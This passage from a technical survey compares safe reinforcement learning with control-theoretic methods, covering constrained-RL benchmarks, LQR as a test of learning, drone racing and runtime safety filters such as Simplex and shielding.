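| PPO with a PID-controlled price | 79% | 1 of 24 |
| FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O, which uses a growing penalty | 71% | 8 of 24 |

The plain Lagrangian method again stayed within the budget most reliably, but it rarely earned the most reward, and no method was best throughout. When the agents had only camera images, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, not even the version of PPO that ignored safety.

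### What the scores leave out

Control theorists regard a limit on average cost as the weakest safety property available. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), who work with reachability methods from control theory, object that existing methods for learning a task and its limits together satisfy the limits only on average. Wagner and colleagues, who work in reinforcement learning, make the same objection. They accept a budget for things like battery use, but not for collisions between a robot and a person.

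Agents also break the limits while they learn. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many standard algorithms are safe only once they have converged. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), Ray, Achiam and Amodei had already proposed reporting the average cost over all of training, but many later benchmark studies looked only at the reward and cost of the final policy.

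CRAX shows how much unsafe behavior during training a final score can miss. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each of four leading methods exceeded the budget during training at the easiest level. On the task where a humanoid must keep below a speed limit, all four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average overshoot on this task was larger than the budget itself. An agent that used exactly its budget throughout would still be in violation for 12.5 million of its 500 million training steps.

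Those 500 million steps are also far more than most physical machines could provide. At the simulated robots' control rates, they would take the simplest robot about 46 days of continuous operation and the six-legged one more than nine months. Training therefore has to happen in a simulator, and a good score applies only to the simulated robot, which may behave differently from a physical one. CRAX's physics engine, for example, does not yet support certain kinds of collision. A proof about a model has the same limitation, but its assumptions are explicit.

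### What benchmarks contribute

RL researchers still have good reasons to use benchmarks. Before Safety Gym, each group tended to test its own algorithm on its own tasks. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark built on Safety Gym, argues for a single platform where everyone tests under the same conditions. Roboticists built safe-control-gym partly to compare control methods with RL.

A shared benchmark can also show that a method's theoretical guarantees do not hold once it is implemented, as happened with CPO. A closer reading of the proof would not have shown how badly CPO's approximations worked on a crowded course. Control theorists learned the same thing from Rohrs's example, where a valid stability proof no longer applied because of a small omission from the model.

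Benchmarks also cover tasks that proofs do not. The humanoid in CRAX has 23 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a speed, whereas grid-based reachability is limited to about five variables. There may be no usable equations for a robot that sees only through a camera. For such tasks, a measured average is often the only evidence of safety, though it is weak evidence.

The comparisons are less reliable than they appear in the tables. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three training runs per method, and still 22% with five. On two tasks the first three runs happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it was. Settings unrelated to safety can also reverse a ranking. On the box-pushing task, reducing the size of PPO's updates raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and they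 overtook FOCOPS.

Even a careful comparison shows only which method is better in the simulator and at the budget tested. It does not estimate how often a real robot would fail.

### Budgets of zero

Some recent work keeps the same formalism but sets $d = 0$. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero, which makes the weakest constraint practically a hard one.

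Standard algorithms perform poorly when the cost limit is zero. Measured cost can never fall below that limit, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. It may start so low that the agent behaves unsafely, or end so high that the agent hardly moves. CPO fails differently, for example when a corridor leads to a room with a prize and a trap. The best policy enters the room and takes the prize, but an untrained agent that enters sometimes steps into the trap. CPO's recovery steps therefore teach the agent to avoid the room before it can learn to avoid the trap. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO never finds the best safe policy in a small example of this kind.

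Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, demands less of each step. It calculates the lowest cost $c_k^*$ that a small step could reach, and requires only a fraction $\beta$ of that improvement:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,[J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*].$$

If the current policy averages 40 violations and the best step would cut that to 36, then with $\beta = 0.75$ the next policy may average at most 37. Within that limit, the algorithm tries to raise the reward.

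Wagner and colleagues prove two theorems. The first covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that every update is exact. The cost then converges to the lowest achievable value, which is zero if any policy achieves zero, and for $\beta < 1$ the reward converges to the best that is possible at that cost. This result holds only in the limit, so it does not guarantee anything about the policy after a particular number of updates. The second theorem concerns the practical version of the algorithm. If the gradients are exact, a small enough step lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero, and does not lower the reward if the two aims do not conflict. In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradients from samples. Neither theorem covers safety during training, which Wagner and colleagues assume takes place in a simulator.

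After 20 million training steps, SB-TRPO completed 98% to 100% of episodes without a violation on three of the seven tasks. On the other four, it completed 66% to 79% without one. No method came close to perfect safety on these harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy goes into use.

### Survival and reachability

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the budget with a minimum probability that the agent "survives" to collect further reward. Each violation reduces the agent's probability of survival. If each violation leaves a 90% chance of continuing, and discounting is ignored, the policy with 25 violations in every episode has about a 7% chance of surviving an episode, while the policy that fails completely in one episode out of 40 has a 97.5% chance.

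So this criterion ranks the policy with the rare disaster above the other. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the average cost can grow without limit while the survival score stays the same. They recommend the method for signals such as strain on a joint, but state that it gives no hard guarantee for individual actions.

Rao and colleagues go further towards control theory. Their agent learns two values for each action. The safety value $Y$ estimates the smallest distance from failure that the policy will ever reach, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The task value $Q$ estimates future reward, but the learning rule caps it by the safety value:

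$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma \min\{\, r + \mathbb{E}[V(s')],\; Y(s,a) \,\}.$$

Here $g$ is the current distance from failure and $V(s')$ is the best task value available in the next state. The full version also includes a disturbance that works against the agent. An action that earns a high reward but leads to failure has a negative $Y$, so the agent ranks it below safe actions.

The resulting theorem is the closest of these to a control theorist's. It requires finitely many states, actions and disturbances, a large enough scale for the safety margin, and a safety value that correctly marks every action that could lead out of the viability kernel. If the task values already produce a safe policy, the averaged course of learning never makes that policy unsafe. Such a policy keeps the system inside the viability kernel at all times, with probability one and against every permitted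 disturbance. Under additional conditions, learning also converges to the best reward a safe policy can earn.

For robots with continuous motion, Rao and colleagues replace the tables of values with neural networks and acknowledge that strict invariance no longer holds. They tested the network version 1,500 times on each of 11 tasks. The highest average cost was 0.03 per run, much lower than for most of the methods they compared it with. If each violation costs 1, an average of 0.03 could still mean a violation in 3% of runs.

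### Safety while learning

Two overlapping groups of researchers at ETH Zurich have addressed violations during training. Both return to learned models and start with a policy already known to be safe.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent explore as long as it can still hand over to a safe policy without exceeding its cost budget. At each step, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the safe policy then takes over. If the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 10, the agent may go ahead when the estimate is 12, but the safe policy takes over at once when it is 16.

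Vignola and colleagues instead draw $M$ random models that fit what the agent knows, and accept a policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If $M$ is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the real system.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. Vignola and colleagues prove the same with probability at least $1-2\delta$. These probabilities refer to whether the learned model's error bounds hold. Even when they do, random noise can push a single episode far over budget, because both theorems limit only the expected cost.

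Both theorems also assume Gaussian noise and a known bound $B$ on the norm of the unknown dynamics, or of their deviation from an initial model. This is the constant that proved so hard to justify for Gaussian processes. Vignola and colleagues' formula for the number of models shows how much depends on it:

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\left(1 - e^{-n\,(B^2/2 + \phi)}\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness increases. With $n = 4$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\phi$ set to zero, which is as favourable as possible, a bound of $B = 2$ requires about 9,000 models. A bound of $B = 5$ requires more than $10^{22}$. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but with fewer models the theorem no longer applies.

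Both groups then trained a remote-controlled race car, which makes 60 decisions a second, to drive around tyres to a goal. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within its budget throughout. In three repetitions, Vignola and colleagues' car also improved on its starting policy and stayed within its budget. Their cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so the budget limited how hard the car hit the tyres on average. Both cars used groups of neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, for which the guarantees are easiest to justify, so the evidence that they were safe comes from these few repetitions.

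## The linear-quadratic problem as a test of reinforcement learning

On benchmarks such as controlling a simulated humanoid, nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers can compare learning methods but can't tell how far each falls short of the best controller. For the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), anyone who has the model can calculate the best score exactly. For this reason, Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed LQR in 2018 as a test of reinforcement learning. Popular reinforcement learning methods did badly on it, and researchers disagreed about how much that mattered.

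### Hiding the model

The test uses a linear system,

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k),$$

and hides the matrices $A$ and $B$ from the learner. The learner may run experiments, choosing actions and recording the states that follow, and must then hand over a controller. An examiner who knows $A$ and $B$ calculates that controller's average cost $\hat J$ and compares it with the lowest possible cost $J_\star$. A good method makes the gap small with little data.

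In *The Linearization Principle*, Recht (2018) justifies such a simple test with the rule of thumb that if an algorithm does crazy things on linear models, it will also do crazy things on complicated nonlinear ones. He thinks a method has to pass linear tests, but doesn't take passing them as proof that it will work elsewhere. In his survey, he adds that many machines behave almost linearly over their working range, partly because engineers work hard to make them do so.

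### Estimating the model and its error

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, worked out how much data a model-based method needs. Their learner runs $N$ separate experiments with random actions, each starting from the zero state. It fits $A$ and $B$ by least squares, bounds the error of the fit, and designs a controller that is stable for every model within that error. With $n$ state variables and $p$ actions, they prove that for large enough $N$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

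$$\frac{\hat J - J_\star}{J_\star} \le C\,\sqrt{\frac{(n+p)\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $C$ depends on the system and the cost. Four times as many experiments halve the bound.

Recht illustrates why the error matters with a simplified data centre that has three heat sources in a row, each with its own cooler. The state lists how far each temperature is from its target. At every step, each deviation grows by 1% of itself plus 1% of the deviation of each neighbouring source. Without cooling, the temperatures rise without limit. The objective penalises a squared unit of cooling 1,000 times as heavily as a squared degree of deviation, so it favours controllers that use little cooling.

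With one heat source alone, the temperature deviation $x$ follows $x(k+1) = 1.01\,x(k) + u(k) + w(k)$. The optimal controller is $u = -0.042\,x$, which shrinks the deviation by about 3% per step. If noisy measurements suggest 0.95 instead of 1.01, the source seems to cool down by itself, the LQR formula returns a gain of only 0.009, and the real deviation grows by about 0.1% per step. A designer who knew that the estimate could be wrong by 0.06 would have chosen a larger gain.

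In Recht's simulations of all three sources, controllers that trusted the estimate often failed to stabilise the system, while those designed to allow for error in the estimate stabilised it much more reliably. Recht acknowledges that trusting the estimate seems to work quite well in industry.

The guarantee covers only the finished controller. During the experiments, the learner applies random actions to a system it does not yet control, and nothing in the method keeps the temperatures within a limit.

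### Acting as if the estimate were true

Control engineers call the trusting approach certainty equivalence: estimate the model, then design the controller as if the estimate were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that once the estimate is good enough, this approach has the better guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the errors in $A$ and $B$, then

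$$\hat J - J_\star \le C'\,\varepsilon^2,$$

whereas the bound for the robust controller of Dean and colleagues shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ typically falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, a hundred times more data reduces the certainty-equivalence bound a hundredfold and the robust one tenfold.

The extra cost grows roughly with the square of the estimation error because the cost is flat around its minimum, where a slightly wrong gain hardly changes it. For the single heat source, an estimate of 1.005 instead of the true 1.01 raises the average cost by 1.7%. An estimate of 1.00, twice as far off, raises it by 7.3%.

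But the theorem holds only for small errors, and Mania and colleagues stress that the robust controller has a stability guarantee at much larger ones. The theorem's condition can be much stricter than stability requires. For the single heat source, their general bound applies only if the error is below about 0.0008, although the controller it covers still stabilises the source when the estimate is 0.05 too low.

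### The price of doing without a model

Model-free methods skip the estimate of $A$ and $B$. One kind learns a value function, the expected cost still to come from each state. Another, the policy gradient, adds random noise $\eta$ to the actions and adjusts the controller according to how the run turned out. For a linear policy $u = Kx + \eta$, the basic version estimates the gradient of the cost as

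$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, C_{\text{run}} \sum_k \eta(k)\, x(k)^\top,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the added noise and $C_{\text{run}}$ is the total cost of the run. The estimate is right on average but extremely noisy, because a single number has to account for every action in the run. Recht points out that subtracting a million from every reward, which does not change which policy is best, would slow the basic method down by a factor of a million.

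Recht compared the methods on a small task, pushing a mass along a line until it rests at a target. From a single run of ten steps, certainty equivalence estimated the model correctly to three digits and produced a nearly optimal controller. A method that learned a value function did equally well. The policy gradient needed thousands of times as much data, even with the refinements Recht had to add to make it converge. On the data-centre problem, the value-function method also failed, doing worse than random search. Recht concluded that model-free methods were unsafe as well as wasteful with data, since many of the controllers they found did not stabilise the system.

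These are two small problems, and Recht chose both. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, made the comparison mathematical. They considered the task of estimating the value function of a given linear controller. A model-based learner estimates the matrix that carries one state to the next, then calculates the value function from it. The model-free learner uses least-squares temporal differences, a classical RL method that fits the value function directly. After many steps $T$, on a family of simple systems with $n$ state variables, the squared errors scale as

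$$\text{model-based: } \frac{n^2}{T}, \qquad \text{model-free: at least } \frac{n^3}{T}.$$

Learning to control a robot with twelve state variables takes on the order of twelve times as much data without a model. At each step, the model-based learner observes how all twelve variables changed, while the model-free learner gets only one equation, for the cost. Tu and Recht also prove that no method can beat the model-based one on this family of problems by more than a constant factor.

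Tu and Recht also found a gap for policy gradients, of several factors of the state and action dimensions. This result covers a narrower class of problems, in which actions are not penalized and the actuators can cancel the state in one step. They chose that class to guarantee that the policy gradient would converge.

### Random search on simulated robots

RL researchers could answer that nobody uses model-free methods for problems this easy. Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, therefore went to the tasks on which RL researchers compared their own algorithms, simulated walking and running in a physics program called MuJoCo. They used no neural network. Their policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u = Mx$, and the learning rule perturbs that matrix at random. It runs the robot once with $M + \nu\delta$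 and once with $M - \nu\delta$, and moves towards whichever earned more:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \left[\, r(M + \nu\delta_i) - r(M - \nu\delta_i) \,\right] \delta_i.$$

Here $r$ is the reward of a run, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\alpha$ and $\nu$ set the step sizes. The full version also puts all state variables on a common scale and ignores the least promising perturbations. The table gives the average number of runs that each method needed to reach a set reward:

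| Simulated robot | Random search, linear policy | Natural policy gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |

Random search reached an average reward of 11,600 on the humanoid, often described as one of the hardest of these tasks. That was the highest reward that Mania, Guy and Recht could find anywhere. Random search also needed at least 15 times less computation than competing methods. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the method also found a nearly optimal controller for a difficult LQR problem.

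The table uses three random starting points per method, following the field's custom of using only a few. Mania and colleagues then repeated the training from 100 starting points. Random search succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on the walker. At that rate, three runs would all succeed less than 1% of the time. Tuning therefore probably contributed much to the good walker result in the table, since the researchers had picked the settings that worked best on those same three starting points. They acknowledge that such tuning makes any method look more efficient than it is, and ask whether the runs used for tuning should count as data.

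In some of the slower runs, the humanoid learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. In a blog post on the study, Recht (2018) concluded that the benchmark tasks were easy. Walking is hard for a real robot because of the moment when a foot hits the ground. The simulator smooths out that moment, so a policy can earn a high reward with a gait that might not work in reality.

NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published the reviews. Two reviewers were enthusiastic. A third shared the worry about the benchmarks but found the paper's argument unconvincing because the researchers had customised the algorithm to the tasks. More complex learning methods, in this reviewer's view, are strong because they are general. The objection has some force, since the humanoid learned nothing useful until the researchers rescaled the state variables. But other RL researchers were already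 using that technique, and their methods had more settings to tune.

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2018), at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *Exploration in Action Space* that random search beats the policy gradient only if the policy has far fewer parameters than a run has actions. Random search explores by changing the policy's parameters, while the policy gradient explores by changing individual actions. A linear policy for the walker has 102 parameters, but a run of 1,000 steps with six motors involves 6,000 action choices. The policy gradient learned faster when training a network with 21,840 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, a task with one decision per image. On an LQR problem with 100 state variables and one action, the policy gradient consistently needed less data for runs of up to 40 steps, and random search needed less only at 160 steps. So random search's success on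 the locomotion tasks does not carry over to large networks that act on camera images.

### Convergence and regret

Learning theorists defended the policy gradient on Recht's own test problem. A linear controller's cost is not a convex function of its gain $K$, so a method that follows the gradient might in principle stop at a poor controller. Maryam Fazel, Rong Ge, Sham Kakade and Mehran Mesbahi showed in 2018 that for LQR this cannot happen. They proved that

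$$J(K) - J_\star \le \mu\,\|\nabla J(K)\|^2$$

for some constant $\mu$, so the gradient vanishes only at the optimum. They also showed that a version that estimates the gradient from random perturbations finds the optimal controller with an amount of data that grows only polynomially.

The proof shows that the method works, but Matni and colleagues note that it covers only systems without noise and does not specify how the amount of data needed depends on the system. It also requires an initial controller that already stabilises the system, so for the data centre, somebody would have to solve the safety-critical part of the problem before learning began.

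Later researchers worked on both gaps. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) addresses the need for a stabilising controller. It also cites a model-free method from the same year whose data requirement grows as $1/\epsilon$ as the permitted excess cost $\epsilon$ shrinks. Certainty equivalence has the same rate, so the large disadvantage of model-free methods in Recht's experiments does not reflect a general limit on how fast they can converge. This comparison of rates does not address the dimension factor that Tu and Recht proved for temporal differences.

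Other theorists counted the cost of learning itself. Their measure, regret, adds up everything that a learner pays over $T$ steps beyond what the optimal controller would have paid on average:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left( x(k)^\top Q\,x(k) + u(k)^\top R\,u(k) \right) - T J_\star.$$

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2011 that regret can be limited to $\sqrt{T}$ growth, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm acts on the most favourable model consistent with the data, but nobody knows an efficient way to find that model. The regret of the first practical algorithms grew faster, as $T^{2/3}$.

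The result on certainty equivalence closed the gap, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the learner adds noise of variance $s^2$ to its actions in order to learn. Over $T$ steps, the noise adds about $T s^2$ to the loss and leaves a model error of about $1/(s\sqrt{T})$. A robust controller's guaranteed loss per step is proportional to this error, so the error adds at most about $\sqrt{T}/s$, and the best choice of $s$ gives a total of about $T^{2/3}$. With certainty equivalence, the loss per step depends on the squared error, so the error adds about $1/s^2$ and the best total is about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, the two totals are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. Mania and colleagues achieved the lower rate with an algorithm that simply adds noise and refits the model from time to time.

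### What the linear problem leaves out

The most obvious objection to the test is that LQR has almost none of the features that lead people to use RL. When a robot's foot touches the ground, the equations of motion change abruptly, so no single matrix $A$ describes walking. An LQR controller also receives the exact state, whereas a robot with a camera receives an image. Dean and colleagues call LQR a relatively easy RL problem because a learner can discover the dynamics from anywhere in the state space and hardly needs to explore. Recht calls control from pixels daunting and lists it as an open problem.

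The objection limits what Recht's principle can establish. If a method leaves a linear system unstable after thousands of runs, an engineer has good reason not to let it learn on a physical machine. But a method whose only fault on LQR is that it needs a lot of data may still be the best one for a task that nobody can model, especially if a fast simulator can supply the data. Recht did not always distinguish between these two failings. His slides for a 2019 talk, *From Learning and Control to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, include the remark that most deep RL algorithms "don't really 'work.'"

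Recht (2020), in *What We've Learned to Control*, recalls that engineers had used certainty equivalence to fly satellites since the mid-1960s. After years of new mathematics, his group had shown that this practice was "already about as well as we could do" on the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). He wrote that the work had brought nobody closer to solving new problems in robotics. He also thought that machine learning researchers were neglecting model predictive control, and compared two robots that caught a ball in a cup. DeepMind's robot used RL, two cameras and a cup the size of a wastepaper basket, and took three days to train. The robot from Francesco Borrelli's group used model predictive control, Newtonian physics, one camera and the ordinary toy cup. The comparison is limited because these were separate demonstrations. The task also suited model predictive control, because the equations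 for a ball in flight are well known.

Recht hoped that machine learning would borrow more from robust control, whose founders had learned from results such as Doyle's counterexample that optimality does not guarantee robustness.

### Learning within safety limits

A learner can have low regret and still be unsafe, because regret measures total cost and that can stay low even if the learner overheats the data centre early on. A learner that must respect a limit from the start has to avoid any action whose effect it cannot yet predict well enough, and earlier algorithms with such limits had only guaranteed regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

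Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that for systems with one state variable and one action the limit need not slow learning in this way. The system is $x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k) + w(k)$, and the learner knows neither $a$ nor $b$. At every step, its action must satisfy

$$D_L \le a\,x(k) + b\,u(k) \le D_U.$$

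Their algorithm satisfies this constraint with high probability throughout learning, and its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in general, because a problem with very loose limits is the ordinary LQR problem, for which $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible rate.

The benchmark is the best truncated linear controller, which applies $u = -Kx$ unless that would break the limit, in which case it adjusts $u$ just enough to stay within it. For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $K = 0.3$, with a limit of $D_U = 2$. At $x = 5$ the linear rule would apply $-1.5$ and lead to an expected state of 3.5, so the truncated controller applies $-3$ instead, which brings the expected state to 2.

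Such corrections also help the learner. While a controller follows $u = -Kx$, the action is always the same multiple of the state, so the learner can estimate only $a - bK$ from the data. Whenever the limit forces a different action, the learner can begin to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. Schiffer and Janson prove that if the limits are tight enough to affect the optimal controller, the learner gains information faster than it would without limits. With looser limits, the problem is close to the unconstrained one.

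The constraint applies to the expected next state, before the noise $w$ is added. If the noise is symmetric and the controller keeps the expected state exactly at $D_U$, the actual state exceeds $D_U$ about half the time. When the noise has a known bound, a designer can subtract that bound from the limit to obtain a hard constraint on the actual state, but Gaussian noise has no bound. Schiffer and Janson also consider only one-dimensional systems, whereas the older $T^{2/3}$ results assume bounded noise but hold for systems with many state variables.

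## Experiments that compare the approaches or combine them

The linear-quadratic problem gives both fields a common test, but it contains no cameras, obstacles or crashes. On harder tasks, researchers can easily end up comparing machines that differ in much more than their control method. Recht did this in 2020 when he compared the two ball-catching robots from their videos. The RL robot had the easier equipment but had to learn to catch by trial and error, while engineers gave the MPC robot Newton's equations. Recht counted the RL robot's three days of training but not the time engineers had spent on the MPC controller, and he didn't report how often either robot missed.

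Comparing the approaches fairly takes care, even on a single machine. MPC needs a model that a model-free learner doesn't have. Every method has settings, and the method that researchers tune longest will probably look best. The two fields also count failures differently. Brunke and colleagues found no simulator that supported both safe RL and learning-based control and gave methods access to prior knowledge of the machine.

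### A simulator for both fields

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers compare methods on three simulated machines: a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor that only moves up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each comes with its equations of motion, which a method may use or ignore. Researchers can impose the same limits on every method. They can also add noise, push the machine, or make its mass differ from the value in the equations.

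Yuan and colleagues compared MPC that corrects its model with a Gaussian process against two model-free algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). They deliberately gave the MPC controller a bad model, with parameters overestimated by 150%. Before any learning, it already performed as well as the RL methods did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience, and it reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the prior model, so the result measures the value of a rough model more than the quality of either learning method.

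The MPC controller and a learned barrier function also reduced violations using far fewer training examples than PPO with a "safety layer", a pre-trained network that corrects risky actions. After training, all three kept to the limits about equally well.

Robustness depended on the kind of disturbance. A policy trained against an adversary that tampered with its actions handled noisy actions well but was less robust to changes in pole length. The model-based controllers were less sensitive to pole length than model-free RL. Yuan and colleagues didn't search for the best settings for each method, so small differences in their results mean little.

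### Drone racing and the choice of objective

The machines in safe-control-gym operate well within their physical limits, but in drone racing a small error in the model can cause a crash. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared RL with two MPC methods, all starting from the same simple model of a quadrotor.

One of the MPC methods, trajectory tracking, spends hours computing the fastest possible flight in advance and then follows it to a timetable. Contouring control follows a path without a timetable and weighs progress along the path against distance from it. The RL policy has no path to follow. It learns in simulation from a reward for getting closer to the next gate,

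$$r(k) = \|g - p(k-1)\| - \|g - p(k)\| - 0.01\,\|\omega(k)\|,$$

where $g$ is the centre of the gate, $p$ the drone's position and $\omega$ its rate of rotation. A collision costs 10 points and finishing the course earns 10.

In simulation, each method flew from 50 random starting positions with a delay of 40 milliseconds. One simulator used the simple model and the other used more realistic aerodynamics. The researchers also flew a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs:

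| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest when its model was accurate, but it crashed the real drone immediately after launch. The fastest flight constantly uses all available thrust, so the controller has none left to correct errors.

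Song and colleagues then tested whether RL did better because it was the better optimiser or because it had a better objective. If it were the better optimiser, it should also outperform MPC when both have the same objective. They trained an RL policy to follow the time-optimal trajectory with the same cost function as MPC, and MPC followed it more closely. Both did badly under realistic aerodynamics. They then trained two RL policies, one to follow the trajectory and one to make progress towards the gates. They didn't vary the drone's parameters during training, a common technique that might otherwise have explained the difference. Under realistic aerodynamics, the trajectory follower failed, while the other policy passed every gate because it had learned to fly nearer the middle of them. Song and colleagues conclude that RL did better because it optimised a better objective.

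They could not test MPC with the better objective, the gate-progress reward, because classical methods cannot optimise it. So one could equally say RL won because it can use objectives that MPC can't. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes a similar case in a realistic racing game, where an RL policy trained with a reward for progress and a penalty for hitting walls beat human lap times. The paper calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting at the limit of a vehicle's handling.

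The RL drone failed in 15% of its real runs, so these results don't make it the safest. An earlier MPC system had completed every run on the same track by holding back some thrust. It took 6.12 seconds a lap, about 14% slower than the RL drone, which matters in a race but perhaps not in a delivery. Song and colleagues later flew an RL policy on a more powerful drone and completed 15 laps out of 15. If the laps were independent, this supports a failure rate below about 18% per lap. The policy also beat three champion human pilots, but it had nearly perfect position data from a motion-capture system in the arena.

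### Simplex and the safety filter

Engineers can combine the speed of a learned policy with the proven safety of a cautious controller by letting the policy act and having a simpler component override it when necessary.

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) explains that it combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. In sorting, for example, a short check can test the output of a fast program that might contain errors, and a slow but proven program can redo the job if the check fails. A moving car is harder because nobody can undo a bad command after seeing its effect, so the check has to predict the effect before the car carries out the command.

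*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one such check. A decision module calculates which states the system could reach if the complex controller acted for one more control interval and a trusted safety controller acted from then on. If any of those states is forbidden, the safety controller takes over immediately.

The car that drives towards a wall can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². It is travelling at 20 m/s, 43 metres from the wall, when a learned policy proposes full acceleration for the next 0.1 seconds. Afterwards the car would be travelling at 20.5 m/s with 41 metres left and would need 42 metres to stop, so the decision module rejects the proposal.

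Later filters differ in how they test an action and what they put in its place. Many choose the nearest action that passes the test:

$$\tilde u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u' \in U_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

Here $u$ is the proposed action and $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the set of actions that the filter accepts in state $x$. For the same car and the same proposal, three common filters do quite different things:

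| Filter | Test | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Could full braking still stop the car one interval later? | Brakes at 5 m/s² |
| Barrier function, with $\alpha(h)=h$ | Does the safety margin shrink slowly enough? | Brakes at 4.25 m/s² |
| Predictive | Does some plan start with this action and end in a safe stop? | Accelerates at about 2.45 m/s² |

The predictive filter leaves the policy the most freedom here, but it has to plan more than four seconds ahead, because the car takes that long to stop. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes such a filter as a separate module that takes the current state and a desired command and returns a command the car can safely carry out. The desired command can come from any controller, or from a human driver whom the filter assists.

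A reachability filter computes the largest safe set in advance. The version described in *Physical AI* (2026) accepts every command while the system is inside that set and calls the safety controller at the boundary. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three other designs by the set of states in which each does not intervene.

Computer scientists developed a related method, shielding, for systems with finitely many states. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters this room before the door has opened". A program turns the rule into an automaton and checks in advance which actions could break the rule. In an early version from 2018, the learning agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The advance computation grows exponentially with the number of states, so the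 method suits small problems.

Aerospace engineers call this kind of protection run time assurance (Hobbs and Feron, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). It usually requires the backup controller to be proven safe in advance, which rules out many good controllers. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions.

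### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared three ways of keeping a learning agent inside a safe set. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either chosen at random or supplied by a backup controller. Projection picks the safe action nearest to the unsafe one. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

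The experiments tested each method on an inverted pendulum and a planar quadrotor, with five RL algorithms and ten training runs per combination. All three methods used the same safe set, so differences in performance came from how each method changed the agent's actions. No agent using one of these methods violated the safety constraints. The unfiltered agents sometimes violated them during training, even after their performance had stopped improving.

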